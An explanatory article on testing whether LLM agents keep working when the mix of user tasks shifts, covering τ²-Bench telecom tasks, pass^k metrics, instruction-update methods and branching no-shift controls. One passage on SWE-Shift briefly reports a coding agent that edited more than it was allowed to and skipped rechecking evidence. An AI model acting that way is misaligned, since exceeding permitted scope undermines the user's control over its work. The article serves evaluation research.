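# Testing whether LLM agents keep working when user tasks change: shift protocols, held-out tests and replication

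## What changes after an agent is deployed, and what it means for behaviour to survive

An LLM agent is a large language model that works through a task by repeatedly calling software tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Companies use such agents to answer customers, write code and search documents. They build and tune an agent on the tasks they expect or find in their logs, but users later bring different ones. Researchers learn little by waiting for this to happen in live use, because they can't control how large the change is or what else changes with it. They therefore change the tasks on purpose, by a known amount, and measure the agent before and after.

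Suppose a mobile phone company has a support agent. In spring, most customers who write in can't send picture messages. By summer, those requests have become less common and most customers complain that their mobile data is slow or not working, though the company has changed nothing on its side. We need to define what the agent consists of before we can say whether it still does its job.

### The parts of a deployed agent

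A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, assembles the model's input at each step, runs the tool calls the model requests and determines when the task is over. Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, define an agent as a pair of the two. So if the phone company changes its harness in June, a different score in July may have nothing to do with the customers.

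At every step, the model also reads a standing text called the persistent instruction. For the support agent, it contains a role, rules of conduct (one tool call at a time, at most 2 GB of extra data per customer) and a troubleshooting manual. This text starts at about 23,000 characters in the telecom agent studied in *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift* (Hsu and Lu, 2026). Some systems then have a model review a batch of failed conversations and add or correct rules in the text.

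Memory is text that the system saves from earlier tasks and shows to the agent in later ones. Hsu and Lu distinguish memory from instruction by how the agent reads them. A harness typically retrieves only the memories that seem relevant, but it includes the whole instruction on every turn. An error in the instruction can therefore affect any conversation, while an error in a memory can affect only the conversations in which that memory is retrieved.

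Companies already sell agents that carry text from one session to the next. Anthropic offers memory as a public beta and a feature named "dreaming" as a research preview (*New in Claude Managed Agents*). According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, a dreaming job reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new, organised memory without the duplicates and stale entries, leaving the old one intact. An agent with this kind of memory may behave differently a few months after deployment, even if nobody has retrained the model.

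### Kinds of change

A distribution shift is a difference between the tasks a system was built or tuned on and the tasks it meets later. The definitions that agent researchers borrow come from Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for testing ordinary machine-learning models. They treat all data as a mixture of domains, where a domain is a group of examples from one distribution $P_d$: the tissue slides of one hospital, say, or the photographs of one wildlife camera. Training and test data are then two mixtures of the same form with different weights:

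$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, and only their weights $q_d$ differ between training and testing. Koh and colleagues use "domain generalisation" for the case where the test domains, such as a new hospital, do not occur in training. This is domain shift in the narrow sense, though they use "domain shift" for the whole family of shifts.

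For the support agent, each type of request counts as a domain, though benchmark authors use the word more broadly, for all of telecom or all of retail. If a tenth of customers asked about mobile data in spring and most do in summer, the company faces a subpopulation shift. If the company starts selling home broadband and the agent gets its first question about a router, that question belongs to a new domain. The distinction is less clear when a type of request was present but very rare, and Koh and colleagues allow for such hybrids.

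WILDS concerns models trained on a known dataset, so its distinction between seen and unseen data does not carry over directly to agents. Nobody outside the developer knows how much phone troubleshooting text a commercial language model was trained on. For an agent, "seen before" can therefore mean only that something appeared in the tasks used to tune the agent's instruction or build its memory.

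By the mixture formula, an agent's overall score can change even when the agent doesn't. Suppose it solves 40% of picture-message requests and 60% of mobile-data requests. If 70% of requests are about picture messages and 30% about mobile data, it solves 46% overall. If the shares are reversed, it solves 54%. For subpopulation shifts, Koh and colleagues usually judge a model by its worst domain instead of its average. For agents too, the score per request type is the one to look at.

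The changes discussed so far are in what users want. An agent's tools and surroundings can also change, and testing that requires a different experiment. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) placed five models in a grid game with a fixed goal, which was to collect keys and leave by a door. The "weather" changed every 25 steps and altered how reliably actions worked, a teleport moved the player every 50 steps, and at step 100 the agent's own moves and sensors became less reliable or more expensive. On the largest grid, the best model finished 38% of games. They also use the term distribution shift, but their result is about how well agents cope with an unreliable environment. The telecom equivalent would be a reset tool that starts to fail, or a new company rule on roaming. If the tools and the requests changed together, an experimenter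 could not tell which change had made the agent less successful.

### Two questions about survival

If the agent is frozen, so that its weights, instruction and memory stay the same, it cannot forget anything. It may still fail to generalise to requests that used to be rare, which can mostly be checked with a test set that has the new mix of requests.

An agent that learns on the job can fail in a second way, by getting worse at tasks it used to handle. In spring, its instruction may gain good rules for picture messages, such as checking that the messaging app has permission to read storage and that the address of the message server is set. In summer, the failures come from data-saver mode and slow VPN connections, so the updates concern those. A rewrite may drop an old rule or add a new one that contradicts it. Nobody notices until picture messages come back in autumn and the agent handles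 them worse than it did in spring. Researchers measure this with backward transfer, the change in score on an earlier kind of task after the agent has learned from other kinds. The change can also be positive, since practice on mobile data may well help with picture messages.

Software teams already use a simpler form of this check. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which start with a low pass rate and leave room to improve, from regression tests, which cover what the agent could already do and should stay close to 100%. A learning agent has to take both kinds of test at several points because it keeps changing. Its behaviour survives a shift if it still succeeds both on requests that have become common and on those that have become rare.

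### A telephone company in software

Measuring any of this requires tasks of known types and a reliable way to judge each attempt. Much of the work on customer-service agents gets both from a family of benchmarks that began with *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from Sierra, a company that builds such agents. A second language model plays the customer, following a script the agent cannot see. The agent has tools to read and change a database, and it must follow a written policy.

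In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money. The policy and the script allow only one correct outcome: the agent returns the bottle, changes nothing else, and tells the customer the two relevant amounts. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the goal state and searches the agent's messages for those amounts. This works whatever course the conversation takes, and no person or model has to judge it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the check is imperfect. For example, an agent that returns the bottle without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but still passes.

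*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added the telecom setting, where the simulated customer has a simulated phone with 30 functions, such as reading the status bar or switching airplane mode. The agent controls only the company's records, so it has to talk the customer through the repair. In a typical task, the phone shows no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent asks for the phone's status and has the customer turn airplane mode off. When there is still no signal, it asks about the SIM card and has the customer reseat it. Grading in telecom depends only on the final state, so for this task a function checks that the phone is connected.

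Tasks of this sort can be put together from small parts because each fault is a separate setting on the phone or in the account, with its own repair and its own test. Barres and colleagues write every such subtask as three sets of function calls:

- initialisation calls, which create the fault (turn airplane mode on);
- solution calls, which repair it using tools that the agent or the customer really has;
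- assertion calls, which test the final state (service is connected).

The benchmark's designers sort the subtasks into 15 groups, with mutually exclusive faults in the same group, then take at most one subtask from each group and join their calls in sequence. A program confirms that the full list of repairs satisfies every assertion and that the task stays unsolved until the last repair. This produces 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses a balanced sample of 114. The retail tasks took much longer to create, because each one required running a trial, reading the conversation and rewording the customer's script repeatedly until only one outcome was possible.

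The large pool matters more than the official sample for experiments on shift. Each task is labelled with its request type and faults, so researchers can draw batches in any proportion without reusing a task. Hsu and Lu built a telecom study this way, with an alternating mix of requests.

However, some request types are harder than others. Under the telecom policy, picture messages need working mobile data, and mobile data needs cellular service, so a picture-message complaint may stem from a mobile-data or service fault. Picture-message tasks take 6.0 actions to solve on average, mobile-data tasks 4.3 and service tasks 2.3. For the 2025 models that Barres and colleagues tested, success fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. The phone company's summer requests are therefore easier than its spring ones, and a frozen agent would probably score higher on them, so a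 rise in the total score after such a shift is not evidence of adaptation.

The tasks have also changed since 2025. In *𝜏³-Bench*, Sierra corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguous wording in the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Outside auditors had found many of these errors. Scores from before and after the corrections are not strictly comparable, so researchers need to state which revision they ran.

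### Counting successes

The same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because both the model and the simulated customer sample their words. Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs of coding agents over whole benchmarks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Researchers therefore run the agent several times on each task and report up to three numbers. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share that it solves in all k.

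With N tasks, m attempts at each, and $c_i$ successes on task i, the estimates are

$$\text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\binom{c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\binom{m-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

The fraction in the formula for pass^k is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the m recorded, all succeed. The fraction for pass@k is the chance that they all fail, so one minus its average over the tasks is the chance of at least one success. For k = 1, both formulas reduce to the mean of $c_i/m$, which is pass@1.

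*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains why estimating pass@k as $1-(1-\hat p)^k$, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate on a task, gives figures that are too low. For example, an agent that solves a task exactly half the time has a true pass@2 of 0.75. Over many samples of four attempts, this estimate averages 0.69, while the binomial formula above averages 0.75. Squaring the observed rate to estimate pass^2 gives figures that are too high, averaging 0.31 against a true value of 0.25.

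When k equals m, as in many agent studies, the formulas become plain counting. Hsu and Lu gave the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the original telecom instruction, 66 test tasks and three attempts at each, 198 attempts in all. It solved 6 tasks every time, so pass^3 is 6/66 = 0.091. It solved 22 at least once, so pass@3 is 22/66 = 0.333. It succeeded in 40 attempts, so pass@1 is 40/198 = 0.202. Only one breakdown of the tasks fits these three figures:

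| Successes in three attempts | Tasks | Successes in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 |
| All tasks | 66 | 40 |

Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials and so passes three in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). That arithmetic holds for one task or a set of equally hard ones, but real sets vary in difficulty. If each of the 66 tasks had the same 20.2% chance of success, we would expect the agent to solve about 0.5 tasks in all three trials and about 32 in at least one. The actual counts were 6 and 22, because the agent's successes cluster on a minority of tasks and it can't do most of the others. Pass^3 therefore depends heavily on which tasks are in the test set and can change a lot when the mix shifts.

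Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service because a company there needs the same result every time, across millions of conversations. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where a developer can generate ten candidates, run the tests and keep one that passes. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, solved 49 of the same 66 tasks at least once but only 16 all three times. If an agent's pass@3 on picture messages holds steady through the summer while its pass^3 drops, the agent can still find the repair, but less reliably. That matters because most customers with a broken phone will not start the conversation three times.

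## Changing the mix of user tasks by a known amount

Hsu and Lu tested an agent on a stream of telecom tasks in which most customers first have trouble with picture messages, then with mobile data, then with picture messages again. The agent's instruction changes after each batch, and the researchers know exactly how many tasks of each type the batch contained. They have published the division of the tasks, the prompts and the result of every run, so readers can follow the design step by step and check how far its conclusions hold.

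### Ten batches and one fixed test

Hsu and Lu took 486 tasks from the telecom pool of τ²-Bench. They held out 66 and divided the other 420 into ten non-overlapping batches of 42 experience tasks. Each batch follows one of two recipes, phase A or phase B, in the order A, A, B, B, A, A, B, B, A, A.

| | Picture messages | Mobile data | Service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each phase A batch | 30 | 9 | 3 | 42 |
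| Each phase B batch | 9 | 30 | 3 | 42 |
| Held-out tasks | 30 | 30 | 6 | 66 |

All three request types occur in both phases and only the mix changes, so this is a subpopulation shift. Service requests, which come from customers whose phones have no signal, stay at three per batch.

Hsu and Lu also kept the mix of customers constant, so the customers don't become more difficult when the requests change. In every cell of the table, a third of the tasks have a simulated customer with a persona labelled easy, a third have one labelled hard, and a third have no persona. The held-out tasks stay the same at every checkpoint, with equal numbers of picture-message and mobile-data tasks. The score therefore can't rise merely because easier requests have become more common, as the phone company's would in summer.

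However, the experience tasks also become easier. The 252 tasks in phase A contain 1,180 faults (4.7 per task), and the 168 tasks in phase B contain 659 (3.9 per task). Phase B may therefore give the agent less to learn from, because the updates draw only on failed conversations.

Each batch goes through the same four steps:

1. The agent attempts the 42 tasks with its current instruction.
2. For every failure, a language model reads the conversation and lists what the instruction lacked.
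3. A further call groups these findings into themes, each with recommended additions.
4. An update method works the recommendations into the instruction, which becomes the next checkpoint.

In step 2, the model also receives a list of the faults in the task. A real phone company wouldn't have such a list, especially for phones that nobody managed to fix, so the agent in this experiment gets better feedback than most deployed agents would.

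Gemini 2.5 Flash plays the agent and also handles diagnosis and updating, while GPT-4.1 plays the customer. In their main experiment, Hsu and Lu tested checkpoints 0, 6 (the end of the second phase A), 8 (the end of the second phase B) and 10 (the end of the last phase A), with three attempts at each held-out task. By checkpoint 6, the agent has already been through one shift and one return, so the scores cover only the second shift and the return from it.

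### The size of the shift

Total variation distance measures how far apart two mixes are. It is half the sum of the differences between their shares:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P(i)-Q(i)|$$

This equals the share of tasks that would have to change type to turn one mix into the other. It is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no type in common. For the two phases,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_A,P_B) = \frac{|30-9|+|9-30|+|3-3|}{2\times 42} = \frac{42}{84} = 0.500$$

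so half the tasks in a batch change type.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly one mix would serve as a forecast of the other. For each type, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, then averages these logarithms over the tasks of the first mix:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_i P(i)\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_A\|P_B) = \frac{30}{42}\ln\frac{30}{9}+\frac{9}{42}\ln\frac{9}{30}+\frac{3}{42}\ln 1 \approx 0.860-0.258+0 = 0.602$$

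KL divergence usually depends on which mix comes first. Here it is the same in both directions because phase B only swaps two of phase A's counts. It becomes infinite if the first mix contains a type that the second lacks. Total variation does not show whether a type is missing from one mix. Moving half the tasks to another type gives a distance of 0.5 whether that type was already common or the agent has never seen it. An experimenter who reports only total variation should also state whether every type occurs in both mixes.

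Both figures depend on how one sorts the tasks. Much of the instruction consists of rules about faults, and one fault, such as a loose SIM card, can cause several complaints. Hsu and Lu therefore repeated the calculation, sorting by the 19 kinds of fault in their tasks instead of by the customer's complaint, and counting each task once for each of its faults. Total variation dropped to 0.246 and KL divergence to about 0.261. If picture-message and mobile-data tasks had no faults in common, total variation would have stayed near 0.5.

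Some faults become much more or less common in phase B. Bad VPN connections rise from 2.1% of all faults in phase A to 9.7% in phase B, and data-saver mode rises from 2.5% to 8.3%. Loose SIM cards, wrong picture-message settings and Wi-Fi calling problems each fall from roughly 8% to between 2% and 4%. But about three quarters of the fault mix stays the same, so many rules that the agent gained in phase A remain useful in phase B. For an instruction made of such rules, the shift is therefore considerably milder than the 0.5 shift in complaints.

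Hsu and Lu also compared the faults within each request type. If the mobile-data tasks in phase B had contained more VPN faults than those in phase A, for example, a later drop in score could have come from the faults rather than the mix of requests. The distance between phases is only 0.062 within picture-message tasks and 0.091 within mobile-data tasks. It is 0.188 within service tasks, but the two phases have just 46 and 37 faults of that type. Two random samples of those sizes, drawn from the same five equally common faults, would differ by about 0.18 on average, so chance may well explain the difference.

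### Three ways to update the instruction

Hsu and Lu ran the same stream of batches with three update methods, all starting from the same instruction. The agent reads plain text in every case.

The flat-text method, called Holistic Context Evolution, gives a language model the whole instruction and the diagnosis. The model returns a complete updated instruction in a single call. The prompt includes a request to check the draft for conflicts and duplicates before finishing.

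GRACE, short for Graph-Regularized Agentic Context Evolution, keeps a second copy of the instruction as a graph. At the start, this graph has 335 nodes, each holding one rule, fact or statement of the agent's role. For instance, its 442 links record that one rule is a special case of another or comes before it in a procedure. A model first edits the nodes related to the diagnosis. In a step called structural analysis, a model then checks the changed nodes and their neighbours for rules that contradict or repeat each other, and repairs or merges them. Finally, a model proposes local edits to the text and a program applies them, leaving every other character unchanged.

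The remaining method, GRACE without structural analysis, uses the same graph and local edits but does not check the rules for contradictions or repetition.

The table gives pass^3 on the held-out tasks. Each figure from checkpoint 6 onwards is an average over five separate learning runs.

| Method | Start | Checkpoint 6 (end of A) | Checkpoint 8 (end of B) | Checkpoint 10 (end of A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
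| GRACE | 0.091 | 0.530 | 0.594 | 0.661 |
| GRACE without structural analysis | 0.091 | 0.458 | 0.303 | 0.248 |
| Flat text | 0.091 | 0.215 | 0.236 | 0.191 |

An earlier version of the paper gives 0.673 for the last GRACE score. In the revised version, Hsu and Lu evaluated one of the five runs three times and used the average.

With GRACE, the number of tasks the agent solved every time rose from 6 to about 44 out of 66. Without structural analysis, the agent gained almost as much by checkpoint 6, then lost more than half of that gain. The flat-text method never gained much. Both weaker methods still finished with higher scores than the original instruction, so Hsu and Lu's term "collapse" refers to a fall from each method's own best score.

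The flat-text result also depends on the measure. Between checkpoints 6 and 8, its pass^3 rose slightly from 0.215 to 0.236, while its pass@3 fell from 0.618 to 0.418. The drop in pass@3 is a net loss of about 13 tasks that the agent could previously solve on some attempts. A researcher who looked only at pass^3 would have concluded that the second phase B did not harm the flat-text agent.

### What happened to requests that became rare

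Because an overall average can hide a loss on one request type, Hsu and Lu also report backward transfer by type. When the stream moves from phase X to phase Y, and type d is not the common one in Y, they define

$$\mathrm{BWT}_d(X\to Y) = \text{pass\^{}}3_d(\text{end of } Y) - \text{pass\^{}}3_d(\text{end of } X)$$

For the phone company, this is the score on picture messages at the end of summer minus the score at the end of spring.

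Elsewhere, Hsu and Lu describe a different interval, from the end of one phase to the end of the next phase of the same kind. For picture messages, that would run from the end of one spring to the end of the next. Picture messages are common again during the second spring, so a measurement over this interval can miss a loss from which the agent has since recovered. A company would want both figures, because customers who write in at the end of summer don't benefit from a recovery the following spring.

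With GRACE, backward transfer was zero or positive except for mobile data in the first cycle, where the score dropped by 0.233 (seven of the 30 held-out tasks) and later recovered. With the flat-text method, backward transfer was persistently negative, and the mobile-data score fell by 0.500 (15 of the 30 tasks) in the first cycle and never recovered.

These differences are large, but they come from a single learning run per method. Hsu and Lu tested every checkpoint only in an initial study and describe the pattern as illustrative. They say their five later runs per method cannot reproduce it because those runs skip the early checkpoints. However, the later runs could supply at least some of the missing evidence for the second cycle. Checkpoints 6, 8 and 10 are the ends of a phase A, a phase B and another phase A, and the formula requires only those three points. The paper's tables give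 only overall scores for these runs. Separate scores for picture messages and mobile data would show whether the flat-text method reliably forgets or did so only in the initial run.

### Shift or accumulation

Hsu and Lu conclude that a GRACE instruction is more resilient to the shift and that a flat-text instruction loses coherence when the mix changes. But an instruction might also get worse with every update, whatever the customers ask about. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every run used the same alternating stream. Hsu and Lu could have added runs with a constant mix by spreading the same 420 tasks evenly, with about 22 picture-message, 17 mobile-data and 3 service tasks in each batch. If the flat-text agent had done just as badly on that stream, the shift would not explain its poor results.

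Some of the evidence points towards accumulation. The average flat-text instruction grew almost linearly from 23,363 to about 82,600 characters, gaining about 5,900 characters per update in both phase A and phase B. Without structural analysis, GRACE's score fell during phase B and again during the phase A that followed. If a shortage of picture-message tasks had caused the first drop, their return should have reversed some of it, unless the agent then lost as much on mobile-data tasks.

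The length of the instruction doesn't fully explain the scores, however. By checkpoint 10, the two graph-based methods had produced texts of similar length, about 51,400 characters with structural analysis and 54,900 without, yet the first scored 0.661 and the second 0.248. Hsu and Lu suggest that repetition explains the difference. When they had language models audit one run per method, the models found an average of 4.85 redundant pairs of rules without structural analysis and 4.15 with it. That is a small gap to explain so large a difference in score. The flat-text instruction had more contradictions than the other two, an average of 3.35 against 1.75 to 1.90, but contradictions could build up under a constant mix too. Hsu and Lu treat these counts only as correlational evidence, partly because the judges are language models and might share the updating model's blind spots.

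Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe another way an instruction can get worse when the tasks stay the same. If a model rewrites a text again and again, details are lost, an effect they call context collapse. Whether this applies to the flat-text method depends on whether it edits its instruction or rewrites it. The paper's main text calls the method an update, but according to Appendix G, one call returns the complete instruction. The prompt fits both descriptions, because the model must make targeted changes, keep unrelated content intact and avoid a rewrite, but must also return the whole text. Whether an old rule about SIM cards survives therefore depends on how faithfully the model copies tens of thousands of characters.

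This risk is smaller for the two GRACE methods, because a program copies the untouched text. So the comparison between flat text and GRACE changes both how the system stores the instruction and whether a model has to write all of it out again. Testing a flat-text method with the same local edits would separate the two effects. Copying errors can't explain every decline in the study, because the version without structural analysis also uses local edits and still declined.

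GRACE also uses more computation, making roughly six model calls per update while the flat-text method makes one. Hsu and Lu point out that GRACE without structural analysis uses half of GRACE's compute budget and its performance still declines, which is some evidence that extra computation alone doesn't explain GRACE's results. They acknowledge that they did not test the flat-text method with five more calls to check its draft.

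The results support a ranking of three methods on one alternating stream of telecom tasks. Telecom support depends heavily on rules and procedures, so it probably suits a graph of rules better than research or open-ended programming would. All the results also come from one agent model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google had announced that it would retire the model in October 2026, so anyone who repeats the study now must choose another.

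### New templates, apps and domains

In the telecom study, the agent has some experience of every request type before the mix changes. *MAGNET* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests larger shifts, in which the agent meets some things that are entirely new. Its agent operates a smartphone from screenshots and has two kinds of memory. One stores workflows, such as the usual steps for finding and installing an app, and the other stores pictures of buttons and icons with a note of what each does.

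Sun and colleagues split two existing collections of recorded phone tasks so that the memory would cover some tasks and not others. The first, GUI-Odyssey, contains instructions that its makers generated from templates and then reworded. Sun and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the templates and sampled 311 tasks from them to test the agent on kinds of instruction its memory didn't cover. They used three quarters of the tasks from the other templates to build the memory and drew 309 test tasks from the remaining quarter.

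The second collection, Amex, covers 58 apps, which they sorted into 12 domains. They withheld three whole domains (sports and fitness, weather, and a group of miscellaneous apps), which gave 259 domain-shifted tasks. From each of the other nine domains they withheld one app at random, which gave 487 app-shifted tasks. They used four-fifths of the instructions for the remaining apps to build the memory and the other fifth to test the agent on those same apps.

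If we count by app, the app-shifted tasks share no apps with the tasks used to build the memory, so total variation is 1 and KL divergence is infinite. If we count by domain, every domain is familiar and the distance is much smaller. A new weather app poses a different challenge to an agent that has already used other weather apps than to one that has used none, and neither distance alone captures this difference. Researchers who build such test sets do best to state the level at which the tasks are new, as Sun and colleagues do.

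Memory had small effects. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B, workflow memory raised success by 1.6 percentage points on familiar GUI-Odyssey templates and by 2.7 on familiar Amex apps. It lowered success slightly on new templates and new apps, but helped in new domains. Icon memory added 0.1 to 0.9 points under most shifts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, both kinds of memory added 0.2 to 1.4 points. A memory that helps on familiar tasks can therefore be useless or mildly harmful on similar ones, and the harm does not necessarily grow with the apparent size of the shift.

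However, the exact order means little, because each of these subsets yields only a few thousand steps and most of the differences are below one point.

These figures also measure only the accuracy of single steps. At each recorded screen, the agent proposes one action, and the step counts if that action matches the one in the recording. An agent that takes a different but workable route loses points, and the figures don't show how many tasks it would have finished. The app-shifted tasks average 16.5 screens and the domain-shifted ones 9.5, so a one-point gain in step accuracy may not mean that the agent completes any more tasks.

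The memory stayed fixed in these tests, so they measure generalisation, not forgetting. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues let the memory change. The agent started with its Amex memory and worked through 61 tasks on AndroidWorld, a live test environment, adding new memories after each pass. After three rounds, its success rate had risen from 31% (19 tasks) to 41% (25 tasks), and only 26% of the workflows and 18% of the icons it retrieved came from Amex. Unlike the telecom study, this experiment did not return to the earlier tasks, so it doesn't show whether the agent had become worse on Amex. The agent also met the same 61 tasks on every pass, so part of the gain may come from remembering them.

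### How real task mixes change

Usage studies give some idea of how a shift of 0.5 compares with real changes in use. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, used language models to classify about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages and technical help from 12% to about 5%. Requests for information rose from 14% to 24%, and requests involving images and other media from 2% to just over 7%. Practical guidance stayed near 29%. Including the small remaining categories, the total variation distance between the two months is about 0.19. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% between June 2024 and June 2025, a distance of 0.20.

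Anthropic (2026) compared conversations with its chatbot Claude in November 2025 and February 2026 for the March edition of its Economic Index. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, a distance of about 0.07 in three months. Anthropic attributes this partly to students' winter holidays and partly to an influx of casual users. The share of the ten most common tasks also fell from 24% to 19%, partly because programmers were moving their work to other Anthropic products, so the mix on one service can change even when people's needs don't.

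Some changes are much faster and reverse themselves. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day and found that personal use rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. The mix therefore moves a distance of almost 0.15 twice a week, alternating much like phases A and B. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April. An eightfold rise moves the whole mix by only seven times the original share, so tax questions would have to make up 7% of conversations on an ordinary day for the distance to reach 0.5.

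| Change | Categories | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Lu, phase A to phase B | 3 request types | 0.50 |
| Chatterji and colleagues, one year | 7 topics | about 0.19 |
| Anthropic, weekday to weekend | personal or other | just under 0.15 |
| Anthropic, three months | work, personal, coursework | about 0.07 |

By this comparison, the telecom shift is more than twice as large as a year of change at ChatGPT, and it happens from one batch to the next. The comparison is rough because these studies use broad categories, and finer ones can only raise the distance. The studies also cover general chatbots with millions of users, whose individual changes partly cancel out. Changes don't cancel out this way for a single company's support agent, because a network failure or a faulty phone update could lead most of its customers to make the same type of request overnight. A shift of 0.5 would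 then be realistic. None of these studies measures the mix of requests at such a company, so we don't know how often this happens.

The protocol would allow smaller shifts, since each task that changes type adds 1/42 to the distance. Changing eight tasks per batch would match the shift in the year of ChatGPT data, and changing three would match the shift in the three months of Claude data.

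## Comparing a changed run with an unchanged one, and measuring recovery

Every run in Hsu and Lu's telecom study alternated between two mixes of requests, so the effect of the shift can't be separated from the effect of repeated updates. Separating them requires a no-shift control, which is a run identical to the test run except that the mix of requests stays the same. The difference between the two runs estimates the effect of the shift.

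### Copying a run at the moment of change

Researchers can create the control by branching. They let one run reach the point of change, save its state and continue from several copies, with and without the change. If they started the control from scratch, the two runs would differ long before the change, because the model samples its words.

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares changed and unchanged runs of coding agents. An agent starts repairing code or adding a feature in a software project. After a set number of actions, the test software saves the files, the conversation and the state of the tools, then restores them as two copies. One copy continues without interruption. In the other, something relevant changes, such as a colleague editing the same code or the user revising the goal.

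Huang and colleagues published 24 cases in full, all with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model failed 20 of them after the change, but it also failed 13 of those 20 in the undisturbed copy. That leaves only seven cases that it solved without the change and failed with it. Both published cases with a revised goal are among the 13, so they don't measure how well the model handles a revised goal.

Across all 120 scenarios, each of the 17 systems tested did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, succeeded in 67% of undisturbed copies and 25% of changed ones. Part of this gap exists because the changed copies have to pass additional checks. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's repair passed the original tests but counted as a failure because the agent had not rechecked the current evidence and had edited more than it was allowed to.

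Two copies of the same saved state can also end differently by chance. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this by continuing some copies with the same model and others with a different one. Even with settings meant to remove randomness, copies of the smaller model departed from the original run more than 90% of the time. On a scale from 0 (identical actions) to 1 (nothing in common), copies made early in the task differed from the original by 0.67 on average when the smaller model continued, and by 0.94 when a larger model took over. Without the same-model copies, an experimenter would attribute the whole 0.94 to the switch, although it is only 0.27 higher than the difference without a switch. The larger model's own copies departed from the original about half the time, so the amount of noise depends on the model and on how the experimenter runs it.

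Chance matters most when researchers count lost successes. Of the cases that GPT-6 Astra solved undisturbed, it also solved 30% after the change, but this doesn't mean that the change caused the other 70% to fail. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half the cases and a 30% chance on the rest. If we ran it twice from the same saved states with no change at all, the second run would solve only 75% of the cases that the first had solved:

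$$\frac{0.9^2+0.3^2}{0.9+0.3}=0.75$$

Running a second undisturbed copy of each case would show how much of the loss is due to chance. The difference between the two average success rates (67% and 25%) doesn't have this bias, because chance affects disturbed and undisturbed copies alike.

### Tools that silently stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) extended branching to a tree of copies. The idea for the test comes from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a psychology test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning.

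Ye's agent schedules meetings. In a typical turn, a user asks for a 75-minute meeting between two colleagues on a Tuesday morning. The agent looks up preferences, time zones and rooms, finds a free slot and drafts a message without sending it. The next turn is a similar request with different names and dates.

To find a slot, the agent can choose from three groups of five tools. All 15 take the same inputs, and nothing in their names or descriptions shows which ones work. Only one group works at a time, and the others return a bare failure message. If we call the groups A, B and C, the schedule is as follows:

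- Group A works in turns 1 to 15 and group B in turns 16 to 40. Every copy shares this opening.
- After turn 40, the run splits into three copies. In one, group A works again. In another, group C works for the first time. In the no-shift control, group B goes on working.
- After turn 65, the copies that switched to A or C each split again in the same way, into a return to an old group, a move to another group and a no-shift control. They end at turn 90.

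The kind of novelty at the second split depends on the branch. The branch now on C can only switch back to A or B, which have both worked before in that branch, so only the branch on A can switch to a group that has never worked.

Each tree has nine endpoints, three at turn 65 and six at turn 90, and takes 265 turns to run (40 + 3 × 25 + 6 × 25). Running the paths separately would take 605 turns, and the paths would no longer share an opening. Ye ran 16 trees for each of four models. The change at turn 15 has no control because it falls within the opening.

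This experiment changes the tools, not what the user asks for. It is still useful here because the branching logic is the same whatever the experimenter changes, and the results show how much a control can alter the conclusion.

### Target share and set-shifting accuracy

Ye's basic measure is the target share, which is the fraction of the agent's calls to the three groups that go to the working group, counted between one change and the next. An agent that calls only the working group scores 1, and an agent that calls one tool from each group every turn scores 1/3.

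Set-shifting accuracy multiplies the shares from all the periods after the first change:

$$\Phi=\prod_{k=1}^{K}s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the target share in period $k$. If one picked a call at random from each period, this would be the probability that all of them went to the right group.

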